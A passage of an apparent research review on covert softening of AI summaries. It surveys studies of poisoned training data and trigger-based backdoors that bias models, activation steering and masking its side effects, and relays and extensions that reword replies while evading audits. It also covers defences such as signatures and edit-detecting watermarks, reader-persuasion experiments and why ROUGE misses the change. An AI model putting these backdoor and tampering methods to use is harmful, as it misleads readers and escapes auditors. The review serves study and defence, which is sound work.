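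Poisoned examples can also slant a summariser without any trigger. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, trained BART and two similar models on 2,000 examples each. They first estimated which examples most influenced a model's output, then used GPT-3.5 to reverse the sentiment of the summaries in those examples. Poisoning 5% of the examples changed the models' summaries only slightly, but poisoning 30% strongly skewed all three models. An attack on this scale suits someone who prepares the training data, because few adversaries could replace that much of another person's data unnoticed.

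The poisoned models also began to copy sentences from the source instead of writing their own. This started at 7.5% poisoned data for BART and 10% for the others, and the researchers could not explain it. Copying would hinder an adversary who wants to replace terms, because a copied sentence keeps the original term, such as "concealed". Reversing sentiment is also a much cruder change than softening, since it often makes the summary contradict the source.

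Lead bias is the tendency of summarisers to rely on a document's opening sentences. Thota and Nilizadeh exploited it by altering the documents rather than the models. When they replaced important opening words with synonyms, the share of BART's news summaries that included the opening fell from 87.4% to 36.2%. For GPT-3.5, it fell only from 92.7% to 87.3%. This attack removes a fact from the summary, so it should be classed as omission.

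### Words and topics as triggers

More recently, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied chat models and assumed a stronger adversary in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. Their adversary is a developer who builds the biased model and offers it for download. He controls the whole training process, so he can poison as much of the data as he likes. In over 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, the team tried to make the model more negative or more positive about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI.

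They compared two kinds of trigger. A word trigger is a specific expression in the user's request, such as "honestly" or "btw", and one of the attacks needs several such words at once. A topic trigger is the subject of the request, however the user phrases it. Topic triggers suit an adversary who wants to soften summaries of reports about a certain company, because he can't make strangers type a secret word, but he can expect their requests to involve that company. The company's name would also work as a trigger, as in model spinning.

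The most effective attack, virtual prompt injection, trains an instruction into the model. The adversary gives a capable model questions about a topic and an instruction to answer them negatively. He then deletes the instruction and trains his own model on the questions and answers alone. The trained model responds as if the instruction were still there. In 2021, model spinning had to work around a lack of slanted training examples, but a capable model can now write them. Training the instruction in also means that a rule about vocabulary doesn't have to stay in a system prompt, where an auditor might find it.

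GPT-5-nano rated how negative the answers were, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 1. The scores are averages, so they don't show how often an attack succeeded. The unaltered model scored 0.13. Attacks with word triggers scored between 0.17 and 0.22, and those with topic triggers between 0.21 and 0.48. Virtual prompt injection scored highest, but this may have little to do with its trigger, because its training answers came from GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2.

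Das and colleagues tested training sets in which 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the examples were poisoned, and concluded that most attacks get stronger as the share rises. But virtual prompt injection scored about the same on the topic of OpenAI with 5% poisoned data (0.51) as with 100% (0.49). Plain training on Llama 2's own slanted answers stayed at about 0.15 on the same topic up to a share of 50%, and reached 0.58 only when every example was poisoned. The quality of the slanted examples seems to matter at least as much as their number. Virtual prompt injection did not change the model's score on a general knowledge exam, which stayed at 0.46.

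Attempts to make the model more positive, which is the direction of softening, mostly failed. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the unaltered model. Llama 2 may already have been so positive that there was little left to gain. Das and colleagues also found that the unaltered model assigned lower probabilities to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which made the positive answers harder to learn.

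This is weaker evidence against trained softening than it seems. The model was giving its own account of a topic, whereas a summary of an inquiry report starts from words like "concealed" and "fatal", which leave plenty of room for milder ones. The results of model spinning fit this explanation. With its default trigger, the positive share of news summaries rose by 24.1 points from a low starting point, while the negative share rose by 14.8 points from a higher one.

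Models newer than Llama 2 (2023) are also vulnerable to backdoors that slant their output. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) shows examples from Llama 3.1 in which phrases that fit naturally into a request trigger biased recommendations or manipulated reviews of scientific papers. Like a softened summary, such a review can be fluent and correctly formatted but give a false judgement.

### Removing a backdoor

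Das and colleagues tested two defences that don't require knowledge of the trigger. One, CROW, trains the suspect model further so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. The theory is that triggers cause irregular jumps. CROW weakened the backdoors but left much of the negativity from virtual prompt injection. It also made the models substantially worse on the knowledge exam, and some models with a positive backdoor became more negative than the original.

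CleanGen compares the suspect model with a clean model during text generation. If the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the clean one does, CleanGen replaces the word with the clean model's choice. It came closer to restoring the original tone and did little harm to the exam scores, but it requires running two models at once.

Neither defence has been tried on softened summaries. CleanGen might have more trouble with them, because a clean model could also plausibly write "managed" after "The firm", and the difference in probability could be too small for CleanGen to flag. Users of a hosted service usually can't apply either defence, because both require access to the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a test that needs only inputs and outputs, but the tester must have a list of possible triggers.

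### Steering without retraining

Someone who runs a model on his own computers can also shift its tone without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to them:

new activations = old activations + λ × (average for positive texts − average for negative texts)

The difference in brackets is the steering vector, a direction that corresponds roughly to "more positive". The strength λ controls how strongly the vector is applied, and a negative value makes the text more negative.

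*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering vectors on summaries with 13 models of up to 70 billion weights. Each vector came from 100 pairs of short texts that differed mainly in one property, such as sentiment. In the smallest Llama model's news summaries, steering raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. A prompt that asked for an optimistic view raised it to 0.27. In larger models, prompts and steering were about equally effective, and combining them had the strongest effect.

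Above a steering strength of 2, the models repeated themselves and sometimes invented happy events that weren't in the source. Moderate strengths did little damage. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, similarity to human summaries stayed about the same up to a strength of 1.5. An adversary who wants only a slightly milder tone can stay within that range.

One of their examples contains a softening that nobody asked for. The neutral summary of an article on the US debt limit includes the phrase "a global economic disaster". When the researchers used steering and a prompt to simplify the language, the phrase became "a big economic problem". This is a single example, but it shows that a vector for one property can weaken a critical term as a side effect.

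In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion weights towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or condoning force, and had an AI judge rate 15 other features of the answers. In 86% of 495 comparisons, a feature changed by more than chance would explain. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the ambiguity comparisons and more contradictory in 91% of the contradiction comparisons. They were often less formal and gave less evidence, though some combinations of model and behaviour showed the opposite.

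A reader might notice such changes, but perplexity, a common automatic check that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, does not reliably detect them. It correlated with the judge's ratings at 0.38 at most. Those ratings are uncertain, since the judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator on most features. The texts were also free answers to questions, and a model may drift less when summarizing because it has a source to follow.

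An adversary could hide some of the traces with the same technique. Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector to return a chosen feature to its original level. This worked in 78% of the cases they treated, and about 93% of the successful repairs kept the intended behaviour. They repaired one feature at a time and treated only answers with extreme changes. They read 484 repaired answers and found no visible defect in 74% of them.

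### Replacing only selected terms

All these attacks target sentiment, stance or a broad behaviour. None of the experiments trained a current large model to replace a chosen set of critical terms in summaries while keeping names, numbers and structure intact. A model trained to sound positive may leave deaths out of a summary or add praise, and either change is easier to detect than the replacement of "fatal" with "serious".

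Training can suppress a single word while the model keeps talking about the subject. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to play a guessing game about a secret word without ever saying it. Comparing these models with the original still revealed related words, such as "selfies" when the secret word was "smile", but this method requires access to both models.

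*Antislop* (2025) has a harmless aim, which is to rid model prose of whole lists of overused expressions. Its methods, some of which retrain the model, removed over 90% of the listed expressions from ordinary writing. They still allowed a listed word when the context required it, such as "tapestry" in an essay on tapestry weaving. An adversary would need to suppress a word like "concealed" even in such contexts, because the word matters most when the source makes it the natural choice.

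To substitute a term, the model must avoid the critical word and find a milder one that fits the sentence, and it must do this only in documents about the protected company. Virtual prompt injection could plausibly train this behavior, given examples from a model that already follows such a rule. To test this, researchers would have to count how many critical terms remain in summaries with and without the trigger, and also check every name and number.

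## Can words be changed after the model has written the summary?

Any program that handles a finished summary before it reaches the reader can replace "concealed" with "managed" and leave every name and number unchanged. Such a selective change is harder to achieve through training. Testing the model and its system prompt won't reveal the change, because there may be nothing wrong with either.

### From the model to the reader

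A summary can pass through several programs before anyone reads it:

1. The model runs on a provider's servers, which send the text out over an encrypted connection.
2. A relay, also known as a router, may receive the text and forward it.
3. The application that asked for the summary receives the text and formats it.
4. A browser displays the result. Browser extensions with the right permissions can read and change the page.

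Developers use relays to manage access keys, switch between models, cut costs and have a fallback, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Relays are easy to add to most tools. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular interactive applications and found that 23 let users supply their own access key or choose the address that handles their requests.

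A relay can change the text even when the connection is encrypted, because encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, and the relay is one of those ends. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the relay ends the user's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. Between the two sessions, it holds the request and the reply as readable text. The user has chosen to connect to the relay, so it doesn't have to break any encryption, and the user's software can't tell whether the reply is the provider's original.

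Some relays abuse this position. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into replies, and two used triggers to avoid detection. The researchers were looking for malicious code and theft, so their figures don't show how many relays reword prose. But a relay that can insert code can also replace a verb in a summary. Like a backdoor, it could do this only when a certain company's name appears, which would let it escape an auditor's test requests.

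Resellers can also switch the model itself. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to sell access to official models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. An audit of three services found widespread differences from the official models' behaviour and signs that some were running a different model from the one advertised. A reseller could soften summaries without editing them, by supplying a model that writes softer ones.

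Browser extensions are the last software that could change a summary before the user reads it. The one in *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a study of planting vulnerabilities in code, needs only clipboard access, a script on the ChatGPT page and a connection to the adversary's server. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) analysed 29 AI-themed extensions, including an email assistant that offered summaries and could extract data from the user's email page. It mainly found data theft and redirection to other sites. Neither work documents an extension that rewords summaries, but the access they describe would be enough to do so.

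### Why altered text looks genuine

Luo and colleagues studied agents, models that carry out actions such as editing files. An agent's reply contains prose for the user and structured commands for the computer. In their attack, the relay changes one command and sends the altered draft back to the same model, which rewrites the prose around it. The model wrote everything the user receives except the planted command.

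In an experiment on a collection of programming problems, the relay replaced secure code with insecure code. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness. The public tests checked only whether the program worked, so a developer who relied on them would have accepted the insecure code.

Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that examining replies afterwards can sometimes detect alterations, although they conclude that it can't separate altered replies from honest ones because the rewritten prose is a genuine sample of the model's writing. A statistical test of whether replies came from the original model's distribution flagged 54.2% of the polished runs, at a setting meant to flag 5% of honest ones. A filter for unpredictable text did worse, catching 30% of the altered solutions to the programming problems and 9% of the altered bug fixes in a second collection.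 The extra rewriting also roughly doubles the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes for an altered reply, which could show up in usage records.

These percentages don't apply to summaries, which contain no commands, but the argument does, probably more strongly. "Managed" already fits the sentence, so the relay can skip the rewriting and leave no trace in the usage records. A single changed verb also provides very little evidence for a statistical test.

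### Signatures by the provider

A digital signature can show that a text has changed since the provider signed it. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs it with a private key. The recipient computes the fingerprint again and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. A relay can alter the text, but it can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key.

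Luo and colleagues built such a system, called sign-c, for agents. For each reply, it signs

record = (session, turn, fingerprint of the request, fingerprint of the commands)

The session and turn stop a relay from passing off an old reply as a new one. The user's software is configured in advance to expect signed replies from the provider, so it treats a missing signature as a failure. It also signs outgoing requests. A version for summaries would need signed requests too, because a relay could otherwise add a line about tone to the request and get a softened summary with a valid signature.

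In tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and produced no false alarms on 694 unaltered ones. It added about three milliseconds per call. However, it needs the provider's cooperation, and Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no provider enforced such a check between user and model.

Sign-c also leaves prose unsigned, so it wouldn't currently protect a summary. Relays often make harmless changes to formatting, and when Luo and colleagues extended the signature to the prose, the system rejected every reformatted reply. A provider might avoid this by signing only the sequence of words and ignoring spacing and layout, but shortening or translating the summary would still invalidate the signature. The researchers say their design can be extended to free text when an agent runs code contained in it, but they did not test this on summaries.

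Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the provider. Their relay, AEGIS, handles readable text only inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the relay's operator can't read or modify. The program in the enclave is designed to pass messages on unchanged, and the user's software checks the program's hardware-signed fingerprint before sending a request. AEGIS forwards the whole reply, so it protects prose as well as commands. It blocked all the attacks in the team's tests and added about six milliseconds per request. A dishonest operator would have no reason to install it, but users could refuse any relay that fails the check.

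Neither method stops a browser extension from changing the page after the check. To catch such a change, the software would have to check the words on the screen.

### Watermarks that reveal edits

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Most watermarks are meant to show that a model wrote a text, even after small edits. A watermark meant to reveal edits must instead break where somebody changes a word.

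Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, designed one for this purpose. In its simplest form, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into groups A and B, and the model is steered to alternate between them. At each step,

probability of a token ∝ e^(score + δ) if it belongs to the group whose turn it is, and e^score if it doesn't

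The score is the model's own rating of the token, and δ sets the strength of the watermark. A detector with the key then looks for pairs of neighbouring tokens from the same group.

Suppose the words in "firm concealed a" belong to groups B, A and B, and someone replaces "concealed" with "managed". The detector flags the edit if "managed" is in group B, because that puts three B words in a row, but misses it if "managed" is in group A, because the pattern hasn't changed.

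The researchers tested the watermark on 139 texts of 100 tokens each from OPT-2.7b, a small model. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash change up to six words in each text to introduce misinformation. People who checked 50 of the edited texts found clear misinformation in 90% of them.

| Tokens changed | Texts | Edits detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 44 | 90.9% |
| 3 to 9 | 36 | 91.7% |

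The figure for one token probably overstates how well the method would catch a substituted term. With two equal groups, about half of all one-token replacements should come from the same group as the original token and go undetected. Inserting or deleting a token normally breaks the alternation, but the results don't separate these edits from replacements. The team also set its detector to a false alarm rate of 10%, so an unedited summary could easily contain a flagged spot. They acknowledge that edits of one or two tokens remain difficult to detect.

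### A watermark can't judge an edit

Anchor-ECC, a later system by several of the same researchers, uses error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to find mistakes in transmitted data. Deng, Siddeek and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Anchor-ECC*. The model writes in blocks of seven tokens, each followed by a boundary word. Every token in the block counts as 0 or 1, depending on its group, and the seven digits have to satisfy certain conditions. One of them is that

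1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₃ + … + 7·x₇

leaves a fixed remainder when divided by 8. If a new third word changes x₃ from 0 to 1, the sum rises by 3 and the condition fails. Only 10 of the 128 possible blocks satisfy all the conditions.

With the strongest watermark, the system flagged more than 99.6% of blocks with random edits in three models, and at most 7.5% of unedited blocks. But every replacement in this test moved a token to the other group, so the test left out swaps within a group, which the system can't detect.

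A second test used edits with a purpose. A language model proposed between six and ten changes to each answer, following one of six motives that the researchers had classed as benign or malicious. These are the results for the strongest watermark:

| Motive | Class | Edited blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar polishing | benign | 89.3% |
| Clarity improvement | benign | 96.7% |
| Style softening | benign | 95.1% |
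| Claim distortion | malicious | 92.7% |
| Stance shift | malicious | 87.7% |
| Source spoofing | malicious | 91.2% |

The rates are similar for both classes because, as Deng and colleagues note, the detector responds to changes in the pattern, not to intent. Judging automatically whether an edit is benign or malicious would also be hard. The classification counts "style softening" as benign and "stance shift" as malicious, but replacing "concealed" with "managed" could fit either category. A watermark can help a reviewer find the altered passage, but the reviewer still needs the source to decide whether the edit did any harm.

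About 9% of the edited blocks kept their original pattern, so the detector missed them. For a single substituted term, the share would probably be closer to half, because Anchor-ECC spreads words with similar meanings across both groups to keep the text natural. A milder synonym therefore has roughly an even chance of being in the same group as the original.

At its strongest setting, the watermark also made text from the model Qwen3-8B much less predictable, raising its perplexity from about 2 to 67. One answer attributed marathon runners' small frames to "competitive modesty". A watermark this strong could itself soften a summary if "concealed" were in the wrong group and the model had to use another word. A weaker setting preserved the text better but flagged only 52% of randomly edited blocks, along with 21% of unedited ones. The older alternating pattern flagged only 39% of edited blocks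 on Qwen3-8B, even at the strongest setting.

### Would the model notice?

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested whether 19 models that anyone can download recognise words they didn't choose. As each model answered 100 simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" it wrote with another word or phrase, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Testing 101 replacements on each question gave 10,100 trials per model.

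Three AI judges then classified the answers. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of answers included a remark that a word was out of place, and between 62% and 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% included a remark that a word had been replaced. Remarks about the odd word usually gave a false explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

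The swaps nevertheless affected the predictions of all 19 models. Cetoli measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token the model gave probability p, so unlikely tokens score high. Each model's average surprisal was higher over the eight tokens after a swap than in a normal answer. Anyone with access to these probabilities may therefore find signs of tampering even if the answer contains no mention of it.

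The benchmark shows that models seldom report even absurd changes to their own text, so the lack of a report is no evidence that a summary is intact. The benchmark can't show how models would react to a mild synonym. A word like "managed" would probably disturb a model's predictions less than "scarf" does, and the rest of the summary might continue in the milder tone. The test also covers only swaps made while the model is writing. If a relay edits a finished summary, the model can't react unless someone sends the altered version back to it.

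### Softening with a valid signature

Signatures and edit-detecting watermarks protect only against changes made after generation. If an operator's instructions, a hidden request in the document or a backdoor leads the model to write "managed", the provider will still sign the summary, and the watermark will be intact. A valid signature confirms where the words came from, but a reader could easily mistake it for a guarantee of accuracy. Signatures are more useful to an investigator who already knows that a summary is softened. If the signatures on both the request and the reply are valid, the relay did not make the change, and the investigator can concentrate on the model, its instructions and the source document.

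## Do readers notice, and does it change what they believe?

Signatures and watermarks can't show whether a summary's wording is fair, so readers have to judge that themselves. A milder word might change a reader's opinion of what happened, make the reader feel misled, or do both. Readers who feel misled can check the source, but those who still trust the summary have no reason to, even if its wording has changed their opinion.

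### Euphemisms that pass as honest

Psychologists have tested the effect of changing a single term in studies that did not involve AI. In *Controlling the narrative* (2022), Walker, Turpin and colleagues described actions to 1,906 US residents in either agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as working at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse". Participants judged the actions more favourably when they read the agreeable term.

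*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes four studies. In the first two, participants rated how much they agreed with each action, how true and how deceptive its description was, and whether the description was strictly speaking a lie. In the third, they judged the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In the fourth, some participants also received factual details about the event.

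Participants considered both kinds of description largely truthful and distinct from lies, and they rated the speakers as more moral and trustworthy than liars. Factual details weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we cannot compare them with the results for AI text below.

If these findings carry over to summaries, "managed" could improve a reader's opinion of the firm without making the summary seem dishonest. A reader who objected would have a weak complaint, because the service could defend the word as a matter of style. The finding about details suggests that short summaries are especially prone to this effect, since they leave most details out. But a summary that keeps the number of deaths next to "a serious defect" gives the reader a fact that counters the milder wording.

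Walker points out that participants knew nothing about the speaker's interests, though people often know something about them in real life. This limitation matters less for AI summaries, because a summary has no visible author with a stake in the matter. A reader who sees "managed" in the firm's own press release, by contrast, can allow for the firm's motives.

Readers' sympathies also affect how honest the wording seems. In experiments on political language, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) found that partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms more than speakers who described the same events neutrally, and distrusted speakers who used the other side's terms. A reader who already likes the firm might therefore trust the softened summary more than an honest one, and the firm's critics would be the most likely to object.

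### Slanted AI text and readers' opinions

In an early experiment with AI, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and their answers in a later survey. Unlike readers of a summary, however, these participants had worked the assistant's suggestions into their own text.

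Conversation with a slanted model can also change opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. One task was to divide a city's remaining funds among four services. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans on average gave education 5.0 percentage points more of the budget and public safety 6.6 points less. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats on average gave education 5.7 points less and veterans 5.5 points more. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different aspects of the issue, so the slant was much broader than term substitution.

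Summaries that people only read have smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

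A summary can change readers' opinions even if everything in it is true. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, in either Wikipedia's summaries or factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. They then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), their answers averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default text, 3.67 after a version with a liberal slant and 3.36 after one with a conservative slant. The liberal version moved readers of all political views, but the conservative one had a clear effect only on conservatives.

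The experiment closest to term substitution is *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products and reversed the judgements by hand, keeping the structure. A camera's autofocus, for example, was "fast" in one version and "slow" in the other. The 278 participants first rated each product from the seller's description, as if buying it for a friend. They then rated it twice more, once after reading the AI summary and once after reading four customer reviews, in either order.

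On average, the summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points on a five-point scale in the direction of its own judgement. The effect depended strongly on tone and order. For someone with an average earlier rating, the researchers' statistical model implies these changes:

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 points up | 0.16 points up |
| Negative | 1.48 points down | 0.62 points down |

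Softening would probably have a smaller effect, because the experiment reversed every judgement in the summary, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real summaries tend to be more measured. But criticism had much more influence than praise in this experiment, which matters for softening because an adversary who softens a damaging summary only needs to weaken the criticism. The sellers' descriptions may explain part of the difference, since they could have left people with a good opinion and little room to raise it.

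Evidence also suggests that milder words can have no effect. In the first of two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), language models replaced emotive words in partisan news with moderate synonyms but kept the narrative structure. Conservative readers did not find the result less biased against conservatives or its headlines more trustworthy. Six language models asked to simulate these readers all wrongly predicted an improvement on both measures, so simulated readers are a poor way to estimate the effect of softening.

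This result makes it doubtful that every milder word changes opinions, but it doesn't show whether softening a critical term does. An emotive word may express only an attitude, while a critical term such as "fatal" also states a fact. Partisan news also covers subjects on which readers already have firm views. Finally, the two measures concern how readers perceived the text, whereas Walker's participants judged the actions themselves. A word could affect a reader's view of an event without changing how biased the article seems.

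### What readers notice

Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model was biased. Of those who had talked to a slanted version, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". This is close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, even though the models were explicitly told to take sides and participants exchanged at least three messages with them. Readers would also need to know how many people suspected the neutral model to interpret the figure properly.

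Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to show a difference. They also asked about bias only after the conversation, so they can't separate the effect of noticing it from other differences between the two groups. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that readers who notice a slant will correct for it.

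People can also misjudge what influenced them. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the seller's description, the AI summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases. This analysis was not part of the original plan, and a source can influence someone without being helpful, but the result suggests that people who say they discount AI summaries may still rely on them.

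Participants also reported whether they had all the information they needed. 89.3% said yes when the AI summary and its source reviews agreed, compared with 80.6% when one was positive and the other negative. Some of the people in the 80.6% may have noticed the contradiction and believed the reviews, as several comments suggest.

Readers of a softened summary have far fewer clues than the participants in these experiments had. Wang's participants could see any contradiction because the reviews were on the screen, but most readers of a summary have nothing to compare it with. Walker became interested in euphemism after noticing that political opponents described the same protesters as "activists" or "extremists", a contrast visible only to someone who hears both sides. Some euphemisms also attract attention by themselves, such as "enhanced interrogation", an odd phrase that many people now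 associate with torture. An ordinary verb like "managed" has no such history. Leaving the task to an AI judge isn't safe either, since Srivastav and colleagues found that such judges also have trouble with covert slant.

### Do knowledge, warnings or the source help?

Knowledge of AI may offer slight protection. In Fisher's experiment, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on one type of topic, and two of the budget results weakly suggested the same effect. But only 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans described themselves this way, and they may have differed from the other participants in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded on several measures. Lower trust might therefore help, though the experiment did not try to change anyone's trust.

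There is better evidence that knowing the subject makes readers less susceptible to wording. Walker and colleagues gave extra details to some participants and not to others, so the details probably explain why the wording had less effect on those who received them. In the search experiment, summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, but summaries that stressed harms did not. People often ask for a summary because they don't know the subject, so they may lack this protection.

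A general warning that AI summaries can be biased would probably do little. Wang and colleagues did not test one, but they argue that their participants were already sceptical and still underestimated the summary's influence. They propose showing people afterwards which source changed their ratings. A warning about softening would also need to tell readers what to check, because "serious" and "managed" are appropriate words in most summaries.

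Access to the source is the most promising remedy. In Wang's experiment, the reviews influenced people about equally whether they read them before or after the AI summary, and the reviews could override an opinion the summary had created. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. The summary had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews, so a service could show part of the source first. Xu and colleagues likewise found that moving the summary from the top of the search page to the middle reduced its effect on attitudes, though not on intentions or support for policies.

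These results probably overstate how much a link to the source would help. Wang's participants received four short reviews and had to read them to complete the task. An inquiry report may have hundreds of pages, and its reader would have to find the passage that says "concealed". The researchers suggest linking each claim in a summary to the reviews that support it. Similar links to passages in an inquiry report would make the word easier to find.

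### Can one softened word matter?

It is reasonable to object that one milder word in a paragraph can hardly change anyone's mind. For most individual readers this may be true. Small effects can still add up across many readers, roughly as follows:

changed decisions = readers × share who rely on the summary alone × (share moved towards leniency − share moved towards severity)

Suppose 100,000 people read a summary and 80% of them never open the source. If softening moves 2% of that group towards a more lenient decision and nobody towards a harsher one, 1,600 decisions change. If it also moves 1.5% towards a harsher decision, the net change is 400. In this invented example, the net change depends on the direction of the shifts as much as on the number of readers.

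Accidental shifts in tone partly cancel out. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had GPT-3.5-turbo summarise 1,000 news interviews. The tone went from negative to neutral in 11.2% of the summaries and from neutral to negative in 8.6%. A rule that always replaces "concealed" with "managed" shifts the tone in the same direction every time. But unplanned slant can also be consistent. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries leaned liberal on a wide range of similar historical events.

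There is some evidence that people rely on summaries alone. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 research in which people who saw an AI summary on a search page were less likely to click on the links below it. The finding doesn't show how many of them went on to make a decision, or how many would open the source before making an important one.

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes this to the summaries' positive framing. But a summary also differs from a review in length and detail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tone. Positive framing is also hard to reconcile with the drift from positive to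 neutral that Alessa and colleagues found in such summaries.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell, one of the researchers on the history experiment, said the effects were modest. He thought they might accumulate with repeated chatbot use, but said this needed further research. He also suspected that the experiment worked because few participants knew about the events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed their opinions.

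Softening can matter even with few readers if one of them has enough power. Suppose an official uses summaries of accident reports to decide which accidents to investigate, and always investigates deaths. If a summary says "serious" instead of "fatal", the official may not investigate that accident, even if the word doesn't change his general opinion of the firm.

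## Why do the usual scores for summaries miss it?

A softened summary can do well on all the usual automatic scores, which developers use to choose a model and to check new versions of it. Some scores count the words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. Others estimate how similar the two texts are in meaning. Faithfulness metrics need no reference. They compare the summary with its source, which readers rarely do, and can check thousands of summaries at once.

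### Word overlap

The best-known overlap score is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. It has several versions:

- ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the summary and the reference share.
- ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that they share.
- ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest series that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

The usual form of the score takes the length of both texts into account:

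score = 2 × matches ÷ (units in the summary + units in the reference)

The units are words for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and word pairs for ROUGE-2. A score of 1 means a complete match.

The reference is the honest sentence from the invented example, "The firm concealed a fatal defect and misled inspectors for years." The altered sentence is "The firm managed a serious defect and engaged inspectors for years." A faithful paraphrase, for comparison, is "For years the company hid a deadly flaw and deceived inspectors." Each sentence has eleven words and therefore ten pairs of adjacent words.

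| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 8/11 = 0.73 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 6/11 = 0.55 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

The altered sentence scores higher on all three versions of ROUGE, although readers learn only from the paraphrase that the firm hid something deadly. The words "company", "hid" and "deadly" add nothing to the paraphrase's score because they aren't in the reference. Moving "for years" to the front also lowers its ROUGE-L score.

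The score counts all words equally, so replacing "fatal" lowers it exactly as much as replacing "a". It also depends on the wording of the reference summary. If the reference uses "serious" where the source has "fatal", a summary that makes the same substitution scores higher than one that keeps "fatal".

### Similarity of meaning

A score that recognises paraphrases should treat the third sentence more fairly. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a widely used one, which works as follows:

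1. A language model called BERT represents each word in both texts as an embedding. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different ones in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.
2. For every word in one text, the program finds the most similar word in the other. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
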